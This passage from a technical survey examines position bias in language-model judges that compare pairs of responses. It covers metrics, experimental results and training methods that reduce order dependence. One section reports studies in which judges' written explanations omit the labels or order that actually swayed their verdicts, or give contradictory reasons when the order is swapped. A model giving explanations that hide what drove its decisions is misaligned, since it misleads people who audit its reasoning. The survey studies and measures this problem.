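| Two (two sets of examples) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three acceptances among the examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7. With one acceptance, it wrongly accepted 33 and wrongly rejected 30. On the full NExT-QA test set, the example set with three acceptances raised the reported accuracy to 82.2%, 26.8 points above the average for the other three example sets. Reported accuracy is the share of answers the judge accepted, so the increase reflects leniency rather than better answers. A skew towards rejection did not lower the reported accuracy.

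Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because the judge already leans towards acceptance, which examples of rejection must first overcome. Their figures give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human annotators did. A constant offset does not explain the asymmetry either, because an offset large enough to raise acceptance from 55% to 86% would lower it to about 20% if reversed.

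The set with three acceptances may instead have been unusual in some other way. Only one set represents each skew, and this one also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix has too little influence to explain so large a jump. Results from prompts with a single example support the direction of the effect. The acceptance rate was 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example showed an accepted answer than when it showed a rejected one. But results varied by up to 18 points between different single examples, so finding no effect from one set of mostly rejected examples is weak evidence that such a skew is harmless.

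*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including questions where it was wrong, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern. A pairwise judge whose examples always favour the first response could pick up the same habit, but the paper did not test pairwise judges.

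### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would be to train copies of the same judge on the same preference pairs, with the gold response first in 50%, 60%, 70%, 90% or 100% of them. The copies' training data would differ only in the order of the responses and the corresponding labels. The test should also include shares below 50%, such as 10% and 30%, because a judge that already favours the second slot may respond differently to a skew in each direction. Each copy would then judge a balanced set of new pairs in both orders.

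The experiment should use both supervised training and reinforcement learning, because the analysis predicts different results for each. Under supervised training, the offset should grow roughly as ln(π/(1 − π)), while order-independent accuracy should change little until π is close to 1. Under reinforcement learning, a judge that is weak on content could collapse to a constant answer at a much lower π. If the offset is about the same at every π, it must come from something other than imbalance, such as the judge's design or earlier training.

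Several runs at each value of π would be necessary. In the Maya experiment, changing only the random seed moved the fixed-order flip rate by as much as 5 points, more than the apparent benefit of shuffling. A single run per setting could easily miss the effect of a skew as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, where 53.3% of gold responses are in the second slot and the predicted offset towards that slot is about 0.13.

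## How can position-following be told apart from content judgment?

The most direct way to tell position-following from content judgment is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Accuracy on the stored order alone can't distinguish them, because on a skewed dataset a judge that follows position may outscore one that judges the content of the responses.

### Three judges on the same 1,000 pairs

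Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and the gold response comes first in 700 of them. One judge always picks the first response. Another uses only content and is right on 65% of pairs, whichever position the gold response is in. A third picks the first response on a random half of the pairs and uses content on the other half, where it is right 65% of the time. The content judgments have no random errors, so they stay the same when the order changes.

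| Judge | Fixed-order accuracy | Accuracy with every pair swapped | Order-averaged accuracy | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Content only | 65% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Mixed | 67.5% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 50% |

In the stored order, the mixed judge gets 350 pairs right by following position and 325 by judging content. After the swap, it gets only 150 right by position but still gets 325 right by content.

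Fixed-order accuracy ranks the three judges in exactly the wrong order, with the judge that never reads the responses at the top and the one that relies only on content at the bottom. Order-averaged accuracy reverses the ranking. Position consistency measures how often each judge picks the same response after the responses switch positions.

### Accuracy in each slot

A researcher who has verdicts on each pair in only one order can still correct for the skew by calculating accuracy separately for each slot. As before, F is a judge's accuracy when the gold response is first and S its accuracy when it is second. Balanced accuracy is their mean, (F + S)/2. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is F + S − 1. Both measures give the same ranking of judges, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

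| Judge | F | S | F − S | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% | 0 |
| Content only | 65% | 65% | 0 points | 65% | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 82.5% | 32.5% | 50 points | 57.5% | 0.15 |

None of these figures depends on π. A general formula for J follows from the way the mixed judge works. Suppose a judge picks the first response on a random share λ of pairs and is otherwise right with probability a. When the gold response is first, following position always succeeds, so F = λ + (1 − λ)a. When it is second, following position always fails, so S = (1 − λ)a. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives

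J = (1 − λ)(2a − 1)

The factor 2a − 1 is the J the judge would have if it always used content, and 1 − λ is the share of pairs on which it actually uses content. For the mixed judge, J is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The same formula applies to a judge that follows the second slot.

J alone can't show why a judge is weak. A judge that always uses content but is right only 57.5% of the time also has a J of 0.15, and so does one that guesses at random on half the pairs and is right on 65% of the rest. The difference F − S is zero for both of these judges, but for the mixed judge it is λ if the judge follows the first slot and −λ if it follows the second.

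*Balanced Accuracy* explains what J means in practice for judges that label single responses, and the same reasoning applies to judges that choose between slots. A judge picks the first response in a share (1 − S) + Jπ of pairs, so J is the proportion of a real change in π that appears in its verdicts. In the earlier example, where system A always comes first and its true win rate falls from 70% to 50%, the content judge's estimate fell by 6 points. The mixed judge's estimate would fall by only 3 points, from 78% to 75%, and the always-first judge would report 100% both times.

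The paper also tests whether the choice of measure matters when selecting a judge. In 100,000 simulated scenarios with skewed labels, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew each judge's two error rates at random, so the difference might be larger or smaller for real judges.

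### Why swapping the same pairs is stronger evidence

F and S are measured on different pairs, so a gap between them doesn't prove that a judge has position bias. Suppose the first slot always holds a stronger model's response. When the stronger model wins, it often wins clearly, and a content judge is right on 80% of those pairs, which is F. When the weaker model wins, the two responses are usually close in quality, and the judge is right on 60%, which is S. F − S is then 20 points, even though the judge ignores position.

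Swapping the order of the responses in each pair removes this ambiguity, because nothing else changes. The judge in this example prefers the same response in every pair after the swap, so its accuracy is 74% in both orders and the apparent lean disappears.

The swap also gives a more precise estimate of F − S. In the 1,000-pair test set, F comes from 700 pairs and S from the other 300, so the standard error of F − S for the content judge is about 3.3 points. A true gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. When the judge evaluates every pair in both orders, only pairs whose verdict changes can contribute to the gap. If 4% of verdicts change, the standard error is about 0.6 points.

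*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with a model that compares pairs of items, notes that earlier published models received the items in only one order. An uneven split between the slots could therefore reflect either position bias or a real imbalance in the items.

### Consistency without correctness

If a judge prefers the same response in both orders, position did not decide its verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong or reached for bad reasons. A judge that always prefers the longer response is consistent in this way, and so is one that always prefers the worse response.

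Reporting order-averaged accuracy alongside consistency solves most of this problem. If A is order-averaged accuracy and C is consistency, the judge is right in both orders on A − (1 − C)/2 of the pairs and wrong in both on (1 + C)/2 − A. The mixed judge is therefore right in both orders on 32.5% of pairs and wrong in both on 17.5%. It is consistent on 50% of pairs, and its accuracy on those is 32.5/50, or 65%, which recovers its skill at judging content.

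*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) reports figures that allow this calculation for recent models. Its benchmark contains 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is nearly identical but contains a planted flaw. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to pick the sounder design each time.

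Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of single presentations but in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order on about 46% of pairs and wrong in both on about 11%. It chose the same response in both orders on 54% of pairs and was right on about 80% of those. Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, and order decided its verdict on roughly 16% to 20%.

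These rates probably overstate how often order matters in ordinary use. The two proposals are very similar, with a median edit of 2% of the text. Ebadian and colleagues also removed items that several models had solved in both orders, which leaves a larger share of pairs on which a model's verdict is likely to change when the order is swapped.

### Random error or position?

A judge that decides every verdict by coin toss has a consistency of 50%, the same as the mixed judge, so a low consistency score doesn't identify the cause.

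Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, derive a limit on how much inconsistency random error can produce. Suppose a judge has a stable preference for one response and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order and of its other verdict. The two verdicts name different responses if the judge picks its preferred response the first time and not the second, or the reverse. The chance of a reversal is therefore

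R = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so random error of this kind can't reverse more than half of the verdicts on average, even if p varies between pairs.

Following position has no such limit. If a judge ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q, its verdicts name different responses whenever it picks the same slot twice. The chance of this is

R = q² + (1 − q)²

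This is 0.5 when q is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as the judge becomes certain to pick one particular slot.

Awuni and colleagues applied these formulas to judges from four families of open-weight models. Each judge compared 1,164 pairs of responses in both orders. The table gives the judges' reversal rates and the estimates of q. The last column gives the highest share of verdicts that could go to the first slot at each reversal rate, which occurs when all of a judge's reversals favour that slot.

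| Judge | Pairs reversed | Estimated q | Highest possible first-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 0.88 | 89% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 0.63 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | Not estimated | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | Not estimated | 71% |

Gemma's reversal rate is far above the limit, so random error can't explain it. A judge that ignored content and picked the first slot 88% of the time would produce the same rate. Yi's is only slightly above the limit. Awuni and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the reversal rates of Llama and Qwen whether their inconsistency comes from random error or from position.

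Another figure in the same paper suggests that all four judges were following position. They picked the first slot in 77.8% of their verdicts overall, and the average of the last column is 77.7%. The two figures can be this close only if nearly every reversal favoured the first slot, whereas random error would have split the reversals evenly. This calculation ignores ties, which made up about 3% of verdicts. It also suggests that the estimate of q for Yi is too low, because the formula assumes that some of Yi's reversals favoured the second slot.

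Counting how many reversals favour each slot is a more sensitive test than the 50% limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least order-sensitive of the judges Zhang and colleagues tested, but its reversals still favoured the second slot by 68 to 38. If both slots were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200 tries.

The limit rises if the judge can declare ties, because random error among three possible verdicts can produce a mismatch on up to two thirds of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs for Llama3-8B, which exceeds even this higher limit. The rates for Qwen-3-4B and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite were 44.4% and 25.3%, both below that limit, so their causes can't be determined from the rates alone.

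Repeating requests gives a better estimate of random error than either limit. If random error were the only cause of reversals, swapping the order would change the winner as often as repeating the request. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating 493 requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, while swapping the order changed it 8.8% of the time in one study and 8.5% in another. Most of the reversals after a swap therefore came from the change of order.

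Those two studies also show that order can affect judgments without an overall lean towards either slot. The model's average probability moved 3.6 points towards the second slot in the first study, but only 0.3 points in the second study, because reversals in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. Comparing F with S would miss order effects that cancel out, but a swap reveals them.

| Cause of inconsistency | Repeating the same order | Swapping the order | Direction of reversals |
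|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Changes some verdicts | Changes about as many | About even |
| A lean towards one slot | Changes few verdicts | Changes more | Mostly one slot |
| Order effects that differ between pairs | Changes few verdicts | Changes more | Can be even |

### Estimating a position term

A statistical model can estimate a judge's lean and its view of quality together. In DIAL, the model by Cai and colleagues introduced earlier, each system that writes responses has a quality score s, and each judge has an order offset b. The log-odds that the judge prefers system A to system B are

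- s_A − s_B + b when A's response comes first
- s_A − s_B − b when A's response comes second

Half the sum of these two log-odds is the quality difference, and half their difference is the offset. Kirin's method does the same with an evaluator's raw scores. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, which gives a quality difference of 0.49 and an offset of 0.90. Without the offset, the judge would pick A 62% of the time. The average of the two observed rates is 60%, slightly closer to an even split, because averaging probabilities doesn't exactly remove the offset.

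The model can sometimes estimate the offset even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C, and the log-odds of preferring the first system are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. If quality differences add up, the A–C difference is the sum of the A–B and B–C differences. The first two log-odds together include the offset twice and the third includes it once, so the offset is 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

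This calculation needs a loop of comparisons. With only two systems in a fixed order, it can't distinguish a better first system from a judge biased towards the first slot. It also can't do so when every response appears in only one pair, unless the analyst gives all responses from the same system a shared score. The calculation also assumes that a judge's preference for A over C is the sum of its preferences for A over B and B over C. If that is false, the model may count the discrepancy as position bias. Showing each pair in both orders avoids this assumption.

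Cai and colleagues first tested DIAL on simulated data with ten systems and four judges, in which the lower-numbered system was shown first 75% of the time. With 20,000 judgments, its typical error in estimating the offsets was 0.039. The methods that ignored order had an error of 0.68, which is just the typical size of the offsets, because those methods set them all to zero.

They then used human preferences from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, and chose the five most order-sensitive of their 21 judges. To create a one-sided dataset, they kept every judgment in which a given system came first and only 5% of the copies in the opposite order. In that dataset, a vote for the first slot looks like a vote for the system that usually occupies it. In a harder version, they added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, regardless of its content.

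The test was how well the scores predicted human choices that the model had not seen. A simple method that pooled all the judgments and ignored order did much worse on the one-sided data, and worse still once the artificial judges were added. A version of DIAL without the position term also got worse when they were added. The full version remained stable on all three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it did so even as the share of swapped copies fell to zero, which is possible because the 20 systems there form many loops.

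The artificial judges were an easy case for the model because their lean was the same on every pair, as DIAL assumes. Cai and colleagues also ran simulations in which the lean varied. When its standard deviation across pairs reached 1, which was more than the lean's typical size, the error in the estimated offsets rose from 0.039 to 0.114. The quality scores also became less accurate, but they were still more accurate than scores based only on the limited human labels.

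Position bias does vary with the material being judged. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two copies of the same plain text, in both orders, and they declared a tie every time. But order affected verdicts when only one of the two responses displayed citations. The paper concludes that the order effect depends on the citations. Another possibility is that identical texts make a tie so obvious that position bias cannot appear. Either way, a judge can pass a test with identical responses and still have position bias when the responses differ.

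A constant offset is best read as an average over the pairs used to estimate it. An analyst can check whether the offset varies by fitting the model separately to different kinds of pairs, such as close pairs and pairs with a clear winner, and comparing the estimates.

### Do written reasons reveal the shortcut?

Many judges explain their verdicts, and reading those explanations might reveal position bias. *Tampered ML* tests this idea. When a model was right in only one order, it was often the order that put the sound proposal first. To find out whether the model had been right only because it preferred the first option, Ebadian and colleagues gave its explanation and a description of the planted flaw to another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, and asked whether the explanation had identified the flaw.

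These explanations usually named the flaw. The rate was 92.0% for Opus 4.6, which has one of the strongest position biases in the study, and 75.7% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge that checked the explanations was told what to look for and may have been lenient, but the rates are high enough to show that most of these verdicts drew on content.

A sound explanation doesn't show that a verdict is independent of position. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often identify the relevant issue even when they pick the flawed proposal, and in some cases criticise the same issue when the order is reversed. In one example, a model objected to a proposal because it left failed runs out of a calculation, then praised the same choice when the order was reversed. Neither explanation mentions order, but a reader who compares them can see the contradiction.

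This also suggests that the mixed judge in the three-judge table is too simple to describe a modern model. The mixed judge ignores either content or position, whereas Opus 4.6 seems to read both proposals and let their order influence how it weighs them. A content score plus a position offset describes that behaviour better.

Order can affect a model's response even when its choice doesn't change. Ebadian and colleagues compared stated confidence and reasoning length on pairs that a model got right in both orders. Several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detecting it also requires testing both orders, because a single long explanation may only mean that the pair was difficult.

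To measure directly whether judges admit to using irrelevant information, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added false labels to pairs of responses, such as one dating the first response to 1950 and the second to 2025. They then swapped the labels without moving the responses. They tested six judges and six kinds of label on 100 pairs each of factual answers from ELI5 and stories from LitBench.

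The verdict shift rate is the difference in how often a judge picks the first response under the two arrangements of labels. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label.

| | Average verdict shift | Average acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 (factual answers) | 18% | 10% |
| LitBench (stories) | 23% | 2% |

The verdict shift is a net figure, so it understates the number of changed verdicts when changes in opposite directions cancel out. On LitBench, the date labels moved Claude-3-Haiku's choices by 71 points, but none of its explanations mentioned them. On ELI5, the labels moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 32 points, and 57% of its explanations mentioned them.

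A model could also mention a label that had little effect on its choices. Qwen3-235B referred to labels about the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Someone auditing the models by their explanations would have missed Claude-3-Haiku's reliance on dates and might have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-235B relied on ethnicity.

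These labels describe a response's source, date or author, not its slot, so the results support a conclusion about position only by analogy. Judges might mention order even less often than they mention labels, since a label is a sentence they can quote and the slot is part of the prompt's layout. The experiments did not measure this.

An earlier study of the same kind also shows why exchanging labels can't replace swapping responses. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the first LitBench story 77% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, and 73% of the time with the labels exchanged. The date made little difference. The model may have favoured the first position, or the better story may have come first in most of the 100 pairs. The stories never changed places, so the data fit both explanations.

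## What reduces reliance on position, and at what cost?

Randomizing the order within each pair stops position from predicting the label, but a judge's verdicts can still depend on position. Training methods that link the two orders of a pair reduce this dependence further. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the scores cancels any remaining position bias, but requires a second call.

### Random order and swap augmentation

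The least demanding fix is to swap the order of the responses in a random half of the pairs, which adds no training time. This leaves π close to 0.5 overall, though not always in small subsets. A model that sees the same random order in every epoch can also memorise each response's position, but drawing a new order for each epoch makes this harder.

Swap augmentation trains on each pair in both orders, with the label changed to match. π is then exactly 0.5, in every subset as well as overall. Let p be the judge's probability of picking the first slot when the gold response is there, and q its probability of picking the first slot when the gold response is second. In supervised training, the gradients for the order offset on the two copies add up to

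(p − 1) + (q − 0) = p + q − 1

A judge that ignores order has q = 1 − p, so the sum is zero. If the judge favours the first slot, the sum is positive and the update lowers the offset. Randomizing the order has the same effect on average, but not for each pair. Neither method corrects labels that annotators chose because of the order.

Wang and colleagues tested swap augmentation in 2024 by training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2-Preference with and without flipped copies of the pairs. They trained the model to write a justification and then name the better response.

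| RewardBench category | With flipped copies | Without flipped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Chat-Hard | 82.2% | 76.1% |
| Safety | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Overall | 88.1% | 86.8% |

They suggest that flipping helped by reducing the effects of position bias. But the skew in this dataset seems too small to explain the 6.1-point gain on Chat-Hard. By the bell-curve calculation, the skew's predicted offset of about 0.13 would lower the score of a judge with 82% accuracy by less than a tenth of a point on a test in random order, and by about 2 points if every gold response were in the position the judge disfavours. Flipping also doubled the number of training examples, and it may have reduced a preference for one position that the Llama model already had.

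Two later studies compared swap augmentation with a balanced single order. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to reason about two responses and pick one. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did the same with CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, using about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to reasoning problems. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. Where J4R has two figures, the second comes from twice as much training.

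| Study and test set | Before training | One order per pair | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, PPE Correctness | 44.1% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| J1, JudgeBench | 37.4% | 32.9% | 27.7% |
| J4R, JudgeBench | 31.1% | 26.6% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| J4R, ReasoningJudgeBench | 31.4% | 24.5% | 28.4%, 22.1% |

Showing both orders helped on JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs. On the two larger test sets, it made no difference or, with equal training time, did worse than a balanced single order. After training, a fifth to a third or more of the verdicts still depended on order, though this share is probably lower in everyday use because the tests consist of difficult pairs.

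Training on balanced data can make a judge more sensitive to order. In the J4R study, CompassJudger-7B learned to imitate a larger model's verdicts, with the labels split evenly between the two positions. The share of its verdicts on ReasoningJudgeBench that depended on order rose from 31.4% to 42.9%.

### A penalty for disagreement

Swap augmentation treats the two copies of a pair as unrelated examples. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both copies in the same training batch and added a penalty when the judge's answers disagree. Their judge reads a question and two responses, then gives a probability that one response is better. If p₁ is the probability it gives a response in the first slot and p₂ the probability it gives the same response in the second, the loss is

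cross-entropy + 0.1 × (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the judge gives the gold response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average cross-entropy is 0.40, and the penalty is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.016, about 4% of the total. The researchers kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the positions. The penalty can't replace the cross-entropy, because a judge that always prefers the worse response with the same confidence in both positions has a penalty of zero.

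They trained the judge on 261,760 human comparisons and tested it in both orders.

| Test set | One order | Other order | Probabilities averaged over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data similar to the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Prompts unlike the training data | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% |

A 3.9-point gap between the orders remained on unfamiliar prompts. The small gaps on the other sets are weak evidence of robustness, since a lean toward one position produces no gap on balanced data. The paper doesn't compare results with and without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

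### A reward for being right in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues replaced the usual reward for each correct verdict with a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders of the same pair. The next table shows the average of each reward for the three judges compared earlier on 1,000 pairs, and for a judge that tosses a coin.

| Judge | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward for being right in both orders |
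|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Half position, half content | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always first | 0.50 | 0 |

Following position on half the pairs lowers the judge's reward by 0.075 under the usual reward and by 0.325 under the consistency reward, so the consistency reward gives the judge an incentive more than four times as strong to abandon position. But a judge that is rarely right in both orders will also receive a reward less often and have less to learn from.

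Compared with ordinary training on both orders, the consistency reward cut order-dependent verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% on PPE Correctness, but only from 27.7% to 26.0% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, training with the reward also seems to have reversed the judge's position bias instead of removing it. Without the reward, the judge was right on 63.1% of pairs in one order and 51.4% in the other. With it, the figures for the same two orders were 52.3% and 64.6%.

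### Comparing the two orders within a group

The J4R judge uses a training method called EIS-GRPO, short for Equivalent Initial State Group Relative Policy Optimization. Ordinary GRPO compares only verdicts on the same prompt, and it treats a pair and its swapped copy as two separate prompts. EIS-GRPO samples 16 verdicts in each order and compares every verdict with the others in its own order and with all 32. The amount by which it reinforces a verdict with reward R, called the advantage, is

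(R − mean of all 32) / SD of all 32 + (R − mean of its 16) / SD of its 16

The difference matters most for a judge that always picks the first slot. All 16 of its verdicts are right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. Rewards are identical within each order, so ordinary GRPO gives every verdict an advantage of zero. EIS-GRPO normalizes across both orders, where the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right verdict gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong verdict gets −1. The update then makes "first" less likely when the gold response is second. In principle, EIS-GRPO can therefore correct such a judge.

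After training with EIS-GRPO, order decided 18.9% of verdicts on JudgeBench and 19.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench, both lower than with balanced data or swap augmentation. Training took no longer than with balanced data. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders was 4.9 percentage points higher than with balanced data on JudgeBench (17 pairs) and 3.7 points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench (about 55 pairs).

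When the researchers removed the part of the formula that compares verdicts within one order, leaving only the comparison across orders, the judge performed almost the same as before training. The method also needs enough samples. With 16 verdicts per pair instead of 32, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders on ReasoningJudgeBench fell from 45.0% to 40.9%, about the same as with balanced data and 32 verdicts.

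J4R also became worse at judging chat. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long-form answers. Training only on reasoning problems probably caused these drops, since a version that started from a weaker general model improved on both tests.

### Balancing verdicts across a batch

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of creative writing that scores each of two responses from 0 to 10. The researchers first fine-tuned it on critiques by Claude-3.5-Sonnet, using 500 pairs in both orders. Before they discarded Claude's wrong verdicts, it had scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. The fine-tuned judge nevertheless strongly favoured the second response, another sign that balanced training data doesn't guarantee a balanced judge.

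Reinforcement learning on balanced data then brought the share of verdicts for the first slot close to one half on average, but the share still varied from batch to batch. To steady it, Jia and colleagues changed the weight of correct verdicts. In a batch of B verdicts, they multiplied the advantage by

- the number of verdicts for the second slot, divided by B/2, if the gold response was first
- the number of verdicts for the first slot, divided by B/2, if the gold response was second

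If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first slot, correct verdicts for that slot get a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second slot get 1.2.

The weighting visibly reduced the variation between batches, but Jia and colleagues don't report whether it made the judge more accurate or its verdicts less dependent on order. An even split across a batch is a weak test of order dependence, because a judge that favours the first slot on some topics and the second on others could produce one without judging any pair the same way in both orders.

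### More consistent or more accurate?

The papers on J1 and J4R often measure success by the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. This share can rise because the judge assesses content better or because fewer of its verdicts change with the order. The published figures for J4R are enough to distinguish these two causes.

| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changes with order | Order-averaged accuracy |
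|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JudgeBench, before training** | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| **JudgeBench, after EIS-GRPO** | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 66.3% |
| **ReasoningJudgeBench, before training** | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| **ReasoningJudgeBench, after EIS-GRPO** | 45.0% | 35.5% | 19.5% | 54.8% |

The share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders rose by more than 7 points on each test, but order-averaged accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement is in consistency. The share it gets wrong in both orders also grew, by about 4.6 points on each test.

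J1's consistency reward had a similar effect. On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while the average accuracy over the two orders fell from 58.8% to 58.3%.

Greater consistency is still useful to someone who can make only one call per pair, because a skewed test order then distorts the score less. It is less useful to someone who already judges each pair in both orders. A verdict that changes with the order is a sign that the judge is uncertain, and training turns some of these verdicts into errors that look reliable because they are the same in both orders.

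### What remains after training

*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on shuffled orders reduces reliance on position. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B chose among 2 to 20 options in a single step, without written reasoning. Before training, shuffling the options once changed 11.9% of Gemma's answers and 20.0% of Qwen's. After three epochs in which every example had a fresh random order, one shuffle still changed 5.6% of Gemma's answers and 6.0% of Qwen's.

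Most of those questions differ from pairwise judging, but one group, about which of two headlines drew more clicks, is similar. After one epoch of training, swapping the headlines changed 22% of Gemma's answers and 30% of Qwen's. The group has only about 100 questions, so the rates are uncertain, but they are far above the average for the whole test. These questions are also hard to answer from the text, and position has more influence on close calls.

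In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B judge on human labels with plain reinforcement learning. This raised the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders only from 59.9% to 61.3%, averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench. Their own method, ConsistRM, reached 65.2%.

Liang and colleagues also report RewardBench accuracy in a single order, which allows a rough estimate of how often order decided the verdict. If accuracy in the other order was about the same, order decided 18% of verdicts before training, 17% after plain reinforcement learning and 12% after ConsistRM.

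During training, ConsistRM samples eight verdicts on a pair, combines them with labels from earlier rounds, and rewards verdicts that agree with the result. It gives an extra reward to written critiques that resemble one another. It does not compare the two orders, so it's unclear why this training should reduce position bias. A judge that strongly favors one position would pick it in all eight samples, and the reward could reinforce that bias. The paper suggests that plain training teaches shallow patterns on difficult examples and that ConsistRM produces more suitable labels.

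Plain reinforcement learning reduced reliance on position more in other studies. It reduced order-dependent verdicts by 4 to 7 points in the J1 and J4R experiments with one order per pair, and Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied little between orders. The benefit probably depends on the starting model and the difficulty of the pairs, so a developer has to measure it for each judge.

### Judging each pair in both orders

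Running the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, works on any judge without further training. The user can then average the scores for each response, or accept a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise record a tie.

With two responses, averaging covers both possible orders, so the final choice can't depend on the original order, apart from random variation in the judge's answers. For longer lists, Teng and colleagues averaged over rotations, which takes one pass per option. Shuffling the list still changed 2.3% to 3.0% of answers because the rotations are only a few of the possible orders.

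Averaging the probabilities from the two response orders always picks the same winner as averaging the log-odds. In the study that used a disagreement penalty, averaging the probabilities gave an accuracy 1 to 2 points higher than the mean accuracy of the two orders used separately.

Some judges give only a verdict, with no score to average. Requiring the same verdict in both orders leaves many pairs undecided. When the order was swapped, the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter version with the consistency reward changed its verdict on 28.7% of PPE Correctness pairs. Jia and colleagues used a stricter filter to choose critiques for training. They kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the gold label in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000 pairs.

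The method also affects how strong a system appears. Suppose the content favours system A over system B on 70% of pairs, the strength of the preference follows a bell curve, and the judge's order offset is half the curve's standard deviation. The three image judges described earlier had offsets of about this size.

| Method | Calls per pair | Pairs left undecided | Measured win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
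| A always first | 1 | 0% | 85% |
| A always second | 1 | 0% | 51% |
| Random order | 1 | 0% | 68% |
| Scores averaged over both orders | 2 | 0% | 70% |
| Agreeing verdicts only, ties dropped | 2 | 34% | 77% |
| Agreeing verdicts, ties counted as half a win | 2 | 34% | 68% |

Dropping ties exaggerates A's lead because the tied pairs are the close ones, and A wins only 56% of those on content. Counting each tie as half a win slightly understates its lead. Random order does equally well here with half as many judgments, so it is reasonable for estimating an overall win rate from many pairs. It is less suitable when individual verdicts matter, because the judge's position bias still decides a third of them.

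The second call uses a lot of compute if the judge writes out its reasoning. J1's pairwise judges write about 500 tokens per verdict, so judging in both orders takes about 1,000. To use less compute, one can judge a sample of pairs in both orders, estimate the position bias, and subtract it from single-order scores on the rest. This would have worked well for Kirin's evaluator, whose bias was nearly the same on every pair, but it works less well if the bias changes with the material.

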